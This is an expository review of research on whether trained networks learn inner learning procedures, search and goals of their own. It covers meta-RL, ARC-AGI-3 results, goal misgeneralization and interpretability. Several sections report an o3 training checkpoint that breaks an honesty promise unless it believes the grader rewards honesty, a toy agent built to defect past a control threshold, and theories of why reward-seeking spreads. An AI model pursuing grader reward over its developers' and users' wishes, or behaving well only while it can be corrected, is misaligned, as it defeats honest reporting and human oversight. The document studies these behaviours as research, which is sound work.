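A pretrained language model might avoid the trap, because it can already make some use of what it finds when meta-training begins. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built on this ability with a method called PAPRIKA. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, play many games from ten groups, including twenty questions, Wordle and Battleship. They then fine-tuned it to prefer its own quick successes to its failures and slower successes. Training on about 22,500 recorded games raised its average success rate by 47% of its original value.

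The more informative tests left one group out of training. In the bandit group, the model had 20 pulls to work out which arm was best. Training only on other games raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%, but the test set contained only one bandit task. On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, training on the other groups helped only minimally. Tajwar and colleagues expect transfer to improve as the number of groups grows, but they have not yet measured this.

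PAPRIKA's model played each game once. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the 2016 design by giving Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the model wrote a reflection, which stayed in its prompt. Each action was credited with 60% of the reward from the next attempt and 36% of the reward from the one after that, so an early failure that yielded useful information could still be rewarded. Compared with ordinary RL using the same number of attempts, success rates were 11 percentage points higher on Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. *MAGE* (2026) applies a similar method to games that include other agents, but rewards only the final attempt. Early losses therefore don't reduce the reward, which removes one of the two conditions for Norman and Clune's trap.

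Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more strictly in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They used a method called ORBIT to train models on five games: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits, Minesweeper, hangman, Wordle and blackjack. The model had three attempts at each task, with the full record of earlier attempts in its prompt, and its reward was the number of successful attempts. They then tested it on two games that were not in training, Mastermind and mazes where it saw only the adjacent squares. The table gives success rates on the third attempt for Qwen3-8B.

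| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary RL on the five games | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT on the five games | 55% | 59% |

In mazes, ordinary RL accounts for most of the gain. With 256 test mazes, each success rate has a margin of error of about six points either way, so ORBIT's ten-point lead is only moderate evidence that training across attempts helped. The Mastermind result is much stronger. Each attempt allows three guesses and the code stays the same, so a model that remembers earlier attempts has nine guesses across three attempts to find one of 120 possible codes. ORBIT rewarded the model for carrying deductions from one attempt into the next, which ordinary RL never did. A model that had already found the code could also repeat it in later attempts.

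Lin and colleagues also trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and plotted their success rates as curves without listing the values. Success rose most with size on the third attempt and less on the second. On the first attempt, it rose only a little and sometimes fell at 14 billion. AdA showed the same pattern. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models spend more of the first attempt gathering information. But the largest model is only 3.5 times the size of the smallest, and for each size they reported the version from the first 100 training steps that did best on the third attempt at the test games. This selection inflates the third-attempt results in particular.

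The 14-billion-weight model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) at high reasoning effort, on average over the two test games. ORBIT needed only 100 training steps. That seems too few to build a learning algorithm from nothing, so the training more likely taught the model to apply abilities it already had. AdA, by contrast, started with random weights and trained on about 100 billion steps of experience.

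### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests frontier models on a similar kind of adaptation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game. A model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

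| Month of 2026 | System | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The first two rows come from Zeng and colleagues and the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports November's perfect score. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, gives the two standard scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The newest result is from a separate competition for systems that run offline. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, in results released on December 4.

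This is the most direct evidence from frontier models for the adaptation claim. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in games whose rules it had to discover by playing. The table is not a scaling curve like AdA's, though, because successive models differ in many ways and nobody varied one factor while holding the others fixed.

### Learning that is written down

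The set-up mattered as much as the model did. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves its earlier reasoning between requests and condenses it when it grows too long. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra under both, with different amounts of reasoning before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Only chosen notes kept | Earlier reasoning preserved |
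|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model's weights and the games are the same within each row, so much of what Astra had worked out about a game must have been in the reasoning that the standard set-up discarded. More effort per move partly made up for the loss. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes had a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

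Zeng and colleagues moved even more of the learning out of the network. Their software, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened, and plan its moves inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.33% on the public games to 95.35%. (Schema replayed games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, which adds something to the total.)

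Reasoning models are hard to compare with the small agents mainly because they can write down what they learn during a task and read it later, while a bandit agent or AdA can hold it only in its activations. On its third attempt at one maze, for example, a model trained with ORBIT wrote that it had gone up from this square before and failed, and that it would try going right. It then reached the goal. The written reasoning can explain that improvement, so there is little need to look for a hidden learning algorithm.

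When a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, usually called chain of thought, that text may still be only part of how it learns. The model can store what it has learned in one place and compute the next update in another. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically how this can happen.

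Their network has a single layer of linear attention. Its prompt contains a record of situations and rewards, and its job is to estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total future reward to expect from it. Each situation has a list of features x, and the estimated value is w·x, where w is a list of weights that starts at zero. The researchers proved that with suitable parameters, each step the network writes is one round of temporal-difference learning:

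w ← w + α · average of (TD error · x),

where the average runs over the whole record. The network writes the new w at the end of its prompt, reads it back, and computes the next one.

If a situation always leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 each time, and each later reward counts half as much as the one before, its true value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. With one feature equal to 1 and a step size of 1, the network writes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, halving the error at every step. If the rewards in the record happened to average 1.1, it would approach 2.2 instead, and further reasoning could not correct the mistake. In the general theorem, error also shrinks by a constant factor with each written step until it reaches a floor, which only a longer record can lower.

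In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues trained such a network on 5,000 random tasks, and its parameters came close to the constructed ones. The theory covers a training objective built from TD errors, so this result is less surprising than if the same procedure had emerged from training on reward alone. The network is also far from a real language model, which has many layers and outputs words rather than lists of numbers.

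Storing intermediate results in the text changes what one should expect to find inside a reasoning model. The regression transformers needed another layer for each additional gradient step, but here one layer is enough for any number of updates. Examining the activations during a single step would reveal one update and no sign of the longer procedure, while reading only the text would show the estimates changing but not the rule that changes them.

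A written record is not always open to inspection either. ARC Prize describes the reasoning that the adapted set-up preserves as "opaque", and reports that Astra developed its own shorthand for tracking game state and planning actions.

### Scores, search and goals

Written reasoning also complicates the claim about search. A model that lists three routes in text, estimates the length of each and takes the shortest has compared options against an objective. If the "system" in the 2019 definition includes the text, such a model is visibly an optimizer, and its objective may be the one that the game or prompt supplies. Schema also plans in writing, but it does so because its designers instructed it to.

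The curves plot success rates, classification accuracy or the number of actions used, and none measures how much a model searches, either in its written output or in its activations. Larger networks would gain more from extra attempts if they searched better, but also if they applied fixed rules to more accurate beliefs. Lin and colleagues come closest to measuring how behaviour changes. After a failed first attempt at a maze, the untrained model visited an average of 1.6 new squares in its second attempt, the model trained with ordinary RL visited 4.1, and the one trained with ORBIT visited 4.7. A simple rule of going somewhere new after a failure would produce the same increase.

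The curves are even less informative about separate goals. All these tests reward success at the task, as did training in the AdA and ORBIT experiments. An agent whose own goal merely coincided with success would therefore get the same score as one that pursued success. Apollo Research and OpenAI have tracked a related tendency, reward-seeking, over one training run of OpenAI's o3, but they were not studying adaptation. The scaling results do measure adaptation, and they strongly support the adaptation claim for large systems, though Norman and Clune's bandit shows that training can also fail to produce adaptation.

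## Whether the learned goal matches the training reward

To find out whether an agent has a goal separate from the training reward, an experimenter has to train it where both lead to the same actions, then test it where they conflict. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with simple video games. Rohin Shah proposed the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something that earns little reward.

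### Coins, cheese and keys

Each agent learned from screen pixels on 100,000 randomly generated levels of its game. The researchers then changed the levels so that the reward no longer appeared together with something that had always accompanied it during training.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end and usually ignored the coin |
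| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The third game has no right answer, because training didn't settle whether colour or shape mattered. The other three are closer to the red-door maze that Hubinger and colleagues imagined in 2019. In CoinRun, running to the end earned the same reward in training as going for the coin, so training didn't favour the coin, and "run right" was apparently easier to learn.

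When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. The maze agent needed more variety. It kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region around the corner.

A wrong goal can survive some variety in the training levels partly because training maximizes average reward. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, and an agent that runs to the end misses it in half of those. With 10 points per coin, the agent loses an average of only 0.005 points per level, which is a very weak signal for correcting the mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimizes regret in whichever levels are worst for the agent. The regret from the same mistake would be 5 points, because it would be measured on those rare levels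 alone. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training gets close to the highest average reward, but not when it gets close to the lowest worst-case regret. In gridworlds, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary random sampling of levels, but they did not always find the minimax regret policy.

### Competence without search

The CoinRun agent is a poor example of an optimizer with the wrong objective. It is a feedforward network, which has no memory from one step to the next, so it cannot learn anything during a level. Even the weakest of the four claims, adaptation, therefore does not hold for it. The game doesn't require search either, since a reflex such as "keep right, and jump when something is in the way" would produce much the same behaviour.

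Langosco and colleagues defined goal-directedness by behaviour, and their own check shows how little the definition requires. They calculated whether a path through a 20-by-20 grid was more likely to come from an agent heading for some square or from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts only to the type of square in front of it. For paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the calculated probability of an agent was 0.9999.

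The researchers had scripted those paths, without using a network, so that each took the shortest route to one fixed square. A table of at most 400 arrows, one for each square, would produce the same routes from any starting point. Under the test, such a table counts as an agent rather than a device, because it reacts to its position and not to the square ahead. But it contains no search or objective, because somebody worked out the routes beforehand.

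The CoinRun network has an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which scores situations by estimating future reward. The researchers found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that chose its moves by that estimate would have stopped there or come back. The actor went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases, so the critic, though the obvious candidate for an internal objective, does not explain what the agent did.

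The keys-and-chests agent also seemed to be chasing images of keys more than following a plan. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them.

The maze agents are harder to judge. Finding the corner of an unfamiliar maze takes some computation, but nobody in this study examined the network's internals to see what kind. The paper states that it does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, meaning a model that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. One of its authors later called this a matter of definition, since an agent that reliably solves mazes could reasonably count as an optimizer even without explicit search. The experiments are good evidence that reward alone does not determine what an agent will pursue in new situations, but they provide almost no evidence that the agent represents a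 goal, as the stricter definition requires.

### A treacherous agent built on purpose

Some writers on alignment expect that a capable system with a separate goal would behave well until its developers could no longer correct it. A programmer tried to build a miniature example and posted the results on LessWrong. The agent moves on a grid, and its loss is the squared distance from the line y = x, minus its height y. It therefore does best by climbing along the line. Training episodes ended at y = 5, and the programmer treated the agent as beyond human control from y = 6. By design, the agent learned its own estimate of the loss and simulated future losses before moving. It followed the line up to the threshold and then left it.

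The true loss never favoured leaving the line. The agent's estimate of the loss was badly wrong in the region it had not seen, and a bug made this worse by letting the planning step alter the estimate so that whatever the agent did looked good. After the programmer fixed the bug, only two of 20 runs showed the treacherous pattern, and less strongly. Eleven were mostly or fully aligned, and the other seven were plainly misaligned or failed to climb. Even in the original run, the learned estimate favoured going up and to the left, but the agent never went left.

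A demonstration of this kind can show that a set of parts can produce a behaviour. It gives very little evidence about whether ordinary training would assemble those parts, because here a person chose them with the behaviour in mind. One commenter could not tell from the post which parts the programmer had hard-coded and which the agent had learned.

### Versions of o3 that side with the grader

When a language model is trained, its reward comes from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. As with the coin, a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions act identically as long as the grader rewards what the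 developers want.

To separate the two, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the models believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a coding convention that the grader supposedly rewards and an opposite one that users or developers prefer. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another on versions with the preferences swapped. They chose this over the easier method of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test.

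The measurement requires a conflict between the two parties. It failed in a preliminary version where the documents described only one party's wishes. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a convention, inferred that the leadership must want to obey EU law, and adopted the convention.

Let R be how often a model's code has some feature f, such as double quotes. The measure is

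Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers use odds because a rate that is already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move.

They applied this to checkpoints, saved versions of a model, from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these are not the models the public used. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over three matters of coding style and 14 sets of tasks, tended to grow during training, though how strongly varied between sets. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little or not at all. This control makes it less likely that later checkpoints were merely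 better at absorbing the documents.

The largest reported change concerns honesty, in a scenario where the model has promised to be honest but can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The last column gives the two rates as log-odds.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
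| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Each rate comes from about 300 samples, so chance cannot explain the difference between the checkpoints. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards task completion therefore changed little, while learning that it rewards honesty made the model keep its word. By the late checkpoint, whether the model was honest seems to have depended on whether it thought the grader would reward honesty.

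To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. They also tested a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

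The trend may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in too many ways to show why, but results from a single model lineage are weak evidence for a claim about reinforcement learning in general.

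### A goal that matches the reward too well

The o3 and CoinRun results are both alignment failures, but they are nearly opposite. The CoinRun agent followed something that had happened to accompany the reward, instead of what the reward was for. The late o3 checkpoint follows its estimate of the reward, at the expense of what the developers wanted. If a model pursues high reward for its own sake, its goal is the training reward itself.

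A model with a separate goal might also seek reward, for example to keep its developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish this model from one that seeks reward for its own sake, since both would do what they believe the grader rewards while the grader is watching.

Unlike the bandit results, the measure provides some evidence about mechanism. To change its behaviour when the documents swap the parties' preferences, a model must have some information about the grader's preferences that affects its choices. This partly meets the "explicitly represented objective" condition in the definition of a mesa-optimizer. Højmark and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Anthropic pushed Claude Fable 5's activations away from a representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

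Neither finding shows search, because a model could apply a simple rule such as "use the style the grader likes" without comparing options. In the Sokoban agents, by contrast, competing routes are visible, but there is no complete score for a plan. The o3 experiment also does not test learning with frozen weights, because the researchers changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning. In some transcripts the models reason in writing about how to satisfy a grader, but the two o3 checkpoints did so at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts on the study's reward-seeking tests. Counting such remarks would therefore have missed most of the change in the honesty test.

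### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Two works may help explain why reward-seeking grows during training, if it does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, offers the hypothesis that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied.

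The underlying idea is selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and that these succeed 80% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time. If training weights each attempt by its success, the share of attempts that involve the grader becomes

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.129.

So the trait rises from 10% to 12.9% in one round, although nobody rewarded it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the general version, which is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Under the simplest form of the equation, a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with success. Their estimates closely followed the changes they observed in language models during reinforcement learning.

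A trait also has to be present before training can select it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate equation for a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of attempts and scores g standard deviations above the alternatives:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π),

where L is the log-odds of the behaviour and κη is a constant of the training recipe. The behaviour scores (1 − π)g above the overall average and appears in a fraction π of attempts, so it gains weight in proportion to π(1 − π)g. The alternatives lose the same amount, which accounts for the 2. At π = 0.01, the log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly than at π = 0.5, so a useful but rare habit can stay rare for a long time.

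Training on varied tasks gives general strategies more practice than tricks that work on only one task. If a model makes 1,000 training attempts on a single task, a trick specific to that task gets up to 1,000 chances to improve. If those attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick gets up to ten chances, while a strategy that carries over fully between tasks still gets up to 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues used much the same reasoning in 2019 to argue that varied environments favour search.

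*Physics of RL* works out the hypothesis in a toy model. It assumes that every attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not. Either approach can eventually reach perfect performance, and each improves faster the more often it is used. Progress carries over between tasks according to how similar they are, but getting better at a task directly does not improve the attempts that reason about reward. The post describes several of these assumptions as unrealistic.

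In its simulations, reward-seeking increased with variety if it gave an advantage on average and carried over to new tasks at least as well as direct skills did, but either condition could fail. One commenter objected that the model leaves out the effort of thinking about reward, which might be wasted if a system already knows how to do the task. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well to new tasks but isn't reward-seeking. The argument favours all general strategies, including harmless ones, so it is not enough to predict which of them a model will learn.

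The o3 data do not test the hypothesis about variety, because they compare stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety. Both the o3 and CoinRun results fit one account, although variety improved the CoinRun agents' goals, which seems to contradict the hypothesis. Moving the coin around removes proxies that sometimes fail to earn reward, but it cannot remove the strategy of working out what earns reward and doing that, because this strategy succeeds wherever the agent can carry it out. Unlike a language model, a CoinRun agent has no notion of a grader, so the coin is the best target available to it.

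The meta-RL agents received the reward as an input, and their experimenters changed what earned it from task to task, so the agents were supposed to learn to pursue reward, whatever earned it. That trait is considered a failure in o3 but a success in RL². Wang and colleagues' bandit agents likewise had only payoffs to go by, with no user or developer whose wishes could conflict with them. Their experimenters judged the inner procedure by the reward it earned.

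## What separates the small experiments from large models

The bandit agents of 2016 received their reward as an input, while o3 had to work out what its grader rewarded. This is one of several differences that matter when someone uses a small experiment as evidence about a frontier model. The table compares the main cases, with a typical frontier model in the last row.

| System | Outer algorithm | Training tasks | Reward an input? | Task boundaries marked? | Memory | Written reasoning | Claim tested |
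|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit agents, 2016 | Policy gradient | Random bandits | Yes | Yes | Activations | No | Adaptation, partly algorithm |
| Sokoban agent | Model-free RL | Levels of one puzzle | No | Yes | Activations | No | Search |
| Regression transformers | Gradient descent on prediction error | Random linear problems | No, correct answers instead | Yes | Prompt | No | Algorithm |
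| AdA | RL with reward prediction | Billions of generated games | Yes | Yes | Activations | No | Adaptation |
| CoinRun agent | Policy gradient | Levels of one game | No | Yes | None | No | Separate goal, from behaviour |
| Llama in the two-choice game | Text prediction | General text | In the prompt | In the prompt | Prompt | Not used | Algorithm |
| ORBIT models | RL after text prediction | Five games | Success visible in the record | Yes | Prompt | Yes | Adaptation |
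| o3 checkpoints | RL after text prediction | Many tasks | No | Yes | Prompt | Yes | Separate goal |
| Frontier model in use | Text prediction, then RL | Text and many RL tasks | Rarely | Often not | Long prompt, saved notes | Yes | |

The best evidence for search comes from the Sokoban agent, which has little in common with a frontier model. It was trained on one kind of puzzle and no text, and it cannot write anything down. Experiments on the systems most like a frontier model have produced evidence about adaptation and goals, but not about search.

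### How the set-ups bias the conclusion

The experimenters designed the meta-RL tasks so that no agent could do well without learning. Wang and colleagues adapted a method that Hochreiter and others published in 2001, in which a recurrent network works through a series of prediction problems and is given the previous step's correct answer at each step. Wang's group replaced the answers with rewards. They also cite work from as early as 1990 on networks that improve at new tasks while their weights stay fixed. Because this kind of training rewards adaptation, the results overstate how readily adaptation would appear where the training tasks do not demand it. The results understate how readily search would appear where tasks require it, because bandit tasks do not. The absence of search in a bandit agent is therefore little reassurance about a system trained on tasks that require search.

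Researchers also favour tasks for which they can compute the best possible play, so that they can compare a trained agent with it. Wang and colleagues point out that this is feasible only for "a very limited set of bandit environments". In the usual examples, a few counts contain all the information the agent needs to remember. Choosing such tasks makes learned procedures look neater and more Bayesian than they would on messier tasks, and again understates search. It also overstates adaptation, because meta-learning often fails on harder tasks. Alver and Precup mention Alchemy, a benchmark with more complicated hidden structure, on which a similar agent did about as well as a random policy unless the experimenters revealed each task's identity during training.

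Biologists make a similar trade-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), breeding programmes remove natural variation from laboratory animals so that other laboratories can replicate results, but highly standardized animals can be less representative of anything outside the laboratory. Some biomedical researchers now expose their mice to microbes again for this reason.

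Meta-RL agents receive their reward as an input, so they never have to work out what counts as success. RL² does poorly when rewards are sparse, which Alver and Precup attribute to the agent having no evidence for updating its belief about the task. A frontier model mostly relies on instructions, error messages and its own judgement, so the bandit results overstate how far learning from reward would carry over to it. Meta-RL experiments also understate how likely separate goals are, because an agent that receives its reward as an input has little use for a proxy. The CoinRun agent did not receive its reward this way, and it adopted a proxy. The lack of reported separate goals in meta-RL agents is therefore weak evidence that other systems won't have them.

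Selective reporting makes inner learners look easier to produce than they are. The bandit plots from Wang's group show only the best settings, and the learning curves for the picture-choosing task average the best 40 of 100 random seeds. With the better architecture, 43% of seeds reached top performance, so a curve drawn from the best 40 can leave out every failure. This selection matters less to the question of what a released model might contain, because the developers of large models also tune heavily and release what works.

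Several mechanisms can fit the same behaviour, as the habit-like explanation of the two-step task showed, and readers tend to credit the agent with the most sophisticated one, which inflates the algorithm and search claims. The same problem arises in language models. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used prompts in which copying a nearby example leads to one answer and combining information from the whole prompt leads to another. Of 17 models, about a third preferred the copied answer, a few were undecided, and the rest preferred the combined answer. All of these models can do what people call in-context learning, but they evidently do it in different ways.

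Unlike bandit agents, language models are trained on text about games, mazes and rewards before they are tested. To the extent that a language model only recognizes familiar tasks, extrapolating from bandit agents overstates the case that it has learned a learning algorithm. But the variety of its training text could also produce more general procedures than any set of bandits would.

Some evidence suggests that text prediction does not reliably teach even simple procedures for using a prompt. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on one to two trillion tokens of web text. In one test, three sentences gave people's birth years, three more each stated that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and a question followed. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and most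 models did no better. Transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50%, but lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. These models had no later training and are far weaker than frontier models, so the result does not show a limit on what large models can learn. But anyone who had predicted their performance from a small network that mastered such puzzles after training on nothing else would have overestimated it.

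### Extrapolating without a common ancestor

Philosophers of biology have long asked what justifies drawing conclusions about people from mice. Levy and Currie distinguish two kinds of inference. Inferences from a theoretical model, such as a set of equations for predators and prey, rest on analogies that the model's builder knows and can state. Inferences from a model organism are empirical extrapolations, often supported by shared ancestry. We can learn about human hearts from mouse hearts partly because both species inherited theirs from a common ancestor.

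A bandit agent and a frontier model share a training method, gradient descent, and in some cases an architecture, but any similarity in what they learn is closer to convergent evolution than to inheritance. Birds and bats both evolved wings because both benefited from flying, but their wings are built differently. Similar training pressure is a fair reason to expect two networks to have similar abilities, but a much weaker reason to expect similar mechanisms. Two models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same text, are more like relatives.

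Another difficulty is the extrapolator's circle, which Khosrowi (2019) raises against some econometric methods in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Those methods require so much knowledge of the target population that a researcher who had it could answer the question from the target alone. The circle is not a problem for showing that frontier models adapt, because testers have watched them learn unfamiliar games and don't need a bandit agent as evidence. It is an obstacle for claims about search, because researchers would have to find the competing routes inside a frontier model to show that it plans as the Sokoban agent does, and they would then no longer need the Sokoban agent as evidence.

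*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on extrapolating from animals, recommends getting around this with comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out a mechanism in the model organism, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. This requires less knowledge of the target than a full account of its mechanism would. But the method needs a known mechanism in the model, which researchers have for the Sokoban agent but so far not for the bandit agents.

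A small experiment can also be valuable even if its results don't extend to large models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists proof of principle among the uses of model organisms, and the Sokoban agent is a proof of principle that training with no built-in planner can produce something like search. *The pea the mouse and the LLM*, a LessWrong post, defends toy problems in machine learning by comparing them to mice. It argues that mice are indispensable because researchers can intervene on them and see causes that complexity would otherwise hide, even though many treatments that work in mice fail in people. This is a good argument for doing toy experiments, but it doesn't establish how often their results carry over to large models.

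### Whether mechanisms recur in larger models

Researchers can check directly whether a mechanism from a small network also appears in a larger one. The best-known case is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces it to two-layer, attention-only networks, where researchers could read the mechanism from the weights. That analysis was much harder in large models, so the paper defines induction heads there by their copying behaviour and then looks for signs that the mechanism is the same.

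*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. In one task, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name. Tigges and colleagues found these steps in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. During training, individual heads lost their functions and others took over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. The circuits differed slightly between sizes, as the smallest of these models did not use one type of head that the others used.

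*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the same mechanisms recur across models. Three one-layer transformers, trained on the same Markov chain from different random starts, ended up with almost unrelated weights, but each relied on only three of the 64 dimensions of its activations. Removing those three dimensions reduced accuracy to chance, and keeping only those three preserved it. The three networks performed the same computation, up to a change of coordinates. Schiffman then examined six language models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. In all of them, a single direction in the activations controlled whether a verb was singular or plural, and flipping it reversed grammatical number throughout whole passages.

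These studies used tasks that favour recurrence. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that even small models could do, and they warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might give different results. In a mild example from Schiffman's own results, networks trained on addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock, all solved it with rotations but used different sets of them.

The evidence on in-context learning itself is less encouraging. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did no more damage than disabling random heads, provided the top function-vector heads stayed intact. Extrapolating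 from the smallest model would therefore greatly overestimate the importance of induction heads in the larger ones. The two mechanisms are related, though, since many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training.

Results can also depend on which layers researchers compare. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) scores how similar different models' activations are, with 1 as the maximum. The score averages 0.875 in the layers before the models settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper concludes that findings about how models process input should carry over from one model to another, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. A low score removes one reason to assume that two models compute an answer the same way, though it does not prove that they compute it differently.

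In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved tools between models, including a direction in the activations that makes a model refuse requests. They tested 110 pairs of models, with 1 to 72 billion weights, and used a linear map to translate one model's activations into the other's. How much transferred depended on which prompts they had used to fit the map. This is good evidence that models represent some concepts in corresponding ways, but sharing a concept of refusal does not imply sharing a procedure for learning or planning.

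*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field has no settled theory of when two models contain the same mechanism. Two components might match in what they do, where they sit, when they appear in training, how they connect to other parts, or how their weights are arranged. Trott followed attention heads that attend to the preceding token in models with 14 to 410 million weights, using nine random seeds for each size. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions in the model varied much more.

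The methods used to find circuits add uncertainty too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two standard circuit-finding methods to the same models and tasks. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. A circuit found in both a small and a large model may therefore reflect the method, or parts that every task uses, more than a shared way of solving the task.

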